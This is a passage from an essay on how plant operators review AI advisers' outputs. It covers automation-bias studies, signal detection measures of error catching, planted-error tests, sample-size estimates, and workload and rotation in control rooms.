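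Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the lumberjack model themselves. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the model predicts that it falls. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. Their earlier experiment with a start-up agent had not shown the expected drop in performance either.

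Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear study had not tested their model properly. The automation was a computerised procedure system that helped crews test the plant's pressure relief system. In the "failure" scenarios, a valve failed to close but the procedure system kept working. A working aid that does more might well help a crew handle a broken valve.

Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of situation awareness, in which operators judged how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure, and with eight crews in each condition it could have missed a real effect. Operators did report more trouble staying involved as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved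 more weight.

The two nuclear researchers answered that a null result is still informative, and that they suspect the effects outside the laboratory are trivially small. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) addressed the underlying disagreement over what counts as a failure. They argue that experimenters have defined failure too narrowly or too broadly, and use three aviation events to show what the narrow definition leaves out.

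The objection about the valve seems to me the decisive one for reviewing AI outputs. The procedure system never gave wrong advice, so the study provides no evidence about whether crews would have caught an error. The objection to relying on students is fair too, and it also applies to the experiments by Manzey and colleagues.

Manzey and colleagues describe more direct evidence from an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or tail. One aid identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially with the aid that recommended a response, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

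However, the three versions of the aid in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment misled similar numbers of students (six, seven and five out of 14). Limiting the AI to a diagnosis may reduce the harm from its errors, but a plant can't rely on this.

### Measuring how well people review

A plant needs some way to tell whether its operators are still reviewing well. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly defines effective oversight by its tangible effect on outcomes. But serious accidents are too rare to show how well operators are reviewing, so the plant has to measure something that happens more often.

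Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose measuring error detection with signal detection theory. They argue that oversight depends on people detecting errors reliably, and that features of the task, the AI system and the person can affect sensitivity, response bias or both. The remedy depends on which has changed. Better evidence on the screen can raise sensitivity, while an operator who has become too accepting may need a reminder of the consequences of missing an error.

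Here are two invented operators, who each reviewed 1,000 outputs over ten shifts. Fifty of the outputs were wrong.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs accepted | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong outputs rejected, of 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Right outputs rejected, of 950 | 60 | 90 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Response bias (*c*) | 0.3 | 1.1 |

Both operators accept 90% of outputs, but A catches four times as many errors. Rejecting 100 outputs at random would catch five errors on average, so B does only slightly better than chance. A manager who looked only at approval rates would see no difference between them.

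Approval rates also change with the AI's error rate. If the error rate doubled to 10%, operator A would accept about 86% of outputs without becoming any stricter. A 100% approval rate would be alarming for this AI, but correct for one that made no errors that week.

Review times have similar problems. A review may be long because the operator was careful, the display was slow or the telephone rang, and short because the operator skipped the evidence or a good interface made it easy to see. Most of the students who missed the first wrong diagnosis would have looked diligent even in a complete record of their clicks. The only sign that they had missed it was that they didn't slow down on it, and a plant can look for that pattern only if it knows which outputs were wrong.

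Engineers can follow up rejected outputs to see what share of the rejections were justified, which would be 40% for operator A and 10% for operator B. The errors that operators accepted stay hidden unless somebody also checks a sample of accepted outputs or plants errors.

The plant first has to decide what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues make this point about unfair outputs, where someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can detect a breach of it. Shift summaries need a standard too. If a summary omits a minor pump repair, one operator may reject it and another may accept it, and neither is mistaken if the plant has no rule about such omissions.

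### Testing an interface with planted errors

The safest place to plant errors is a simulator, where an operator who accepts a wrong diagnosis can ruin only an imaginary batch. A test for the invented plant might include:

- a summary that gives an impossible time for pump B's return to service
- the faulty-thermometer diagnosis, which fits some of the readings and contradicts others
- a recommendation based on readings that are four minutes old
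- a log summary that leaves out a closed valve on the standby cooling line
- a real fault for which the AI raises no alert.

Tests that plant errors in the AI's output should include subtle errors as well as obvious ones, because operators can catch an absurd answer without reviewing it carefully. The errors should also arise as they would in the plant. Instead of writing a wrong diagnosis by hand, testers could simulate a stuck valve, give the AI the valve's commanded position rather than its actual one, and use whatever diagnosis it produces. The operator then has the same chance as in real life of working out why the AI went wrong.

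A test of how many AI errors operators will catch should have an error rate close to the real one, so most of the outputs should be right. If every output were wrong, an operator could get a perfect score by rejecting everything, and if half were wrong, operators would be far more suspicious than they are at work. To compare two interfaces, a plant could also run shorter sessions with more errors, as long as it compares sensitivity (how well operators tell right outputs from wrong ones) and does not report the catch rate as a forecast.

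Deadlines should also match the work. In the urgent case, operators should have two minutes for review in some trials and 20 seconds in others. They should also have their usual other tasks, because people review better when they have nothing else to do. Some operators should face the same faults without the AI, as in the life-support experiment, to show how many of the mistakes come from its advice.

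After an operator misses an error, testers can stop the simulation and ask what the operator saw, as Manzey and colleagues did. If the operator never opened the cooling display, the designers need to make it easier to reach. If the operator opened it and remembers a normal water flow, the designers need to make the abnormal value easier to notice.

Individual trials do not show how a crew works together. NUREG-0711, the US nuclear regulator's guide for reviewing human-factors programmes, calls for a final stage of integrated system validation. Representative operating crews use the complete control room in realistic scenarios, normally on a full-scope simulator, and the designers have to show that equipment, software and people together keep the plant safe. The scenarios include instrument and interface failures. An AI adviser would add another kind of failure to that list, wrong advice shown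 on screens that are working normally.

A second reviewer may not catch what the first one missed. Kupfer and colleagues mention a flight-simulator study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as single decision-makers. In a control room, the supervisor may accept the AI's diagnosis because the operator has accepted it, while the operator assumes the supervisor will object if anything is wrong.

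### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose operators catch about 80% of planted errors. A standard approximation gives the number of errors needed to estimate that rate within a chosen margin, with 95% confidence:

*number of errors = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin²*

If one output in 20 is wrong and an operator reviews 100 outputs a shift, the test takes:

| Margin around 80% | Planted errors | Outputs in total | Operator shifts |
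|---|---|---|---|
| ±20 points | 16 | 320 | 3 |
| ±10 points | 62 | 1,240 | 12 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 4,920 | 49 |

About 60 planted errors are enough for a useful estimate of the share that operators catch. An estimate from 16 could not distinguish operators who miss almost nothing from operators who miss two errors in five. Comparing two interfaces requires about 80 errors on each for a four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement in that share from 60% to 80%.

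These figures assume that the result for each error is independent. Showing all 62 errors to one operator would mostly measure that operator, since people in the alien-medicine experiments differed consistently in how much they overrelied on the AI. If each operator sees six errors and results from the same person correlate at 0.1, the test needs 62 × (1 + 5 × 0.1) = 93 errors, and so about 16 operators.

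The urgent case is much harder to measure. Students who had met one wrong diagnosis were far less likely to follow the next, so a crew can show only once how it responds to the AI's first serious error. A plant with six crews gets six results. If all six caught the error, the true miss rate could still be as high as 39%:

*highest likely miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of crews)*

Lowering that limit to 10% takes about 30 crews without a miss, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. No single plant can test that many crews, but several plants with the same interface could pool their results. Until then, a crew trial can reveal a bad design, but six successes are only weak evidence that the design is good.

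### Planting errors in live work

A plant could collect results faster by adding false outputs to the operator's real queue. Airport security software already does something similar, adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and telling the screener straight afterwards that the threat was artificial. Planted errors might also keep operators alert, since experiencing a single failure kept the students checking for the rest of their session.

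In a control room, an operator may act on a planted diagnosis, for example by shutting a valve, before anyone reveals that it is a test. A colleague could also read it on another screen and pass it on by radio. A real disturbance might begin while the operator is dealing with the false one. And an operator who knows that some outputs are tests may mistake a real but strange warning for another test, which could be worse than complacency.

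I think these risks are acceptable only for slow work such as log summaries and maintenance forecasts. The software would have to reveal each planted error as soon as the operator responds, block any action based on it, and delete it from the plant's records. It should stop planting errors whenever an alarm is active. With two planted errors a shift, about 7% of outputs would be wrong instead of 5%, and a plant would need 31 operator shifts to reach 62 planted errors.

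For urgent diagnoses, engineers can replay a recorded shift in the simulator instead. The operator sees real readings and real AI outputs, some of which were wrong, and the operator's actions cannot affect the plant. A replay cannot respond to those actions as a full simulation does, but it is good enough to test whether the operator notices the errors.

### Time, rotation and the right to slow down

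Well-trained operators with a good interface can still review badly if they don have enough time during their shift. Gaube and colleagues list time, resources and clear responsibilities among the conditions for effective oversight. They warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

In one of the few long studies of this work, Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each week the tutors had to comment on at least five conversations, alongside their teaching. They found the workload manageable but the task repetitive, and they often did not know whether their comments changed anything. One tutor called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

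The tutors also gave inconsistent feedback, noticed this, and asked for a common standard. After two months the researchers changed the interface. Tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review, and a page for sharing interesting cases with each other. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions, but only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered.

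This is limited evidence for a control room, because the study followed eight people in a low-stakes job and did not measure how many of the assistant's errors they caught. A filter that makes review more interesting could even do harm in a plant if operators reviewed the interesting outputs and skipped the dull ones, which can also be wrong.

Control room operators are probably unsure whether their checking makes a difference, and this is easy to address. When an operator rejects a diagnosis, the interface can later show what the maintenance crew found, such as "Cooling valve stuck half open. Your rejection was correct." The operator learns that checking made a difference and also gets feedback on errors, which is missing during a long run of good outputs.

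Workload affects how thoroughly people check. The students in the life-support experiment cut corners mainly on faults that took several steps to verify, and an operator with other duties has more reason to do so. Rotating operators between the review queue and more active work is a sensible precaution against drifting attention, though none of these studies tested it. They should switch at a quiet moment, because the new reviewer needs time to learn the state of the plant.

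Operators also need permission to leave outputs unreviewed. Suppose a busy shift cuts the time for reviewing 100 routine outputs from an hour to 30 minutes. In the simple model of error detection, with *τ* at 60 seconds, an operator who reviews all 100 at 18 seconds each catches 1.3 of the five errors and accepts the other 3.7. An operator who reviews 50 at the normal 36 seconds each, and marks the rest "not reviewed", catches 1.1 errors and accepts only 1.4. The remaining 2.5 are in the unreviewed outputs, which someone can check later. This works only for outputs that can wait, and only if managers do not count the unreviewed ones against the operator.

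In the urgent case, the operator should be able to gain time by opening the standby cooling line without asking permission or proving that the AI is mistaken. If a supervisor blames the operator for a batch spoiled this way, the next operator will be slower to open the line.
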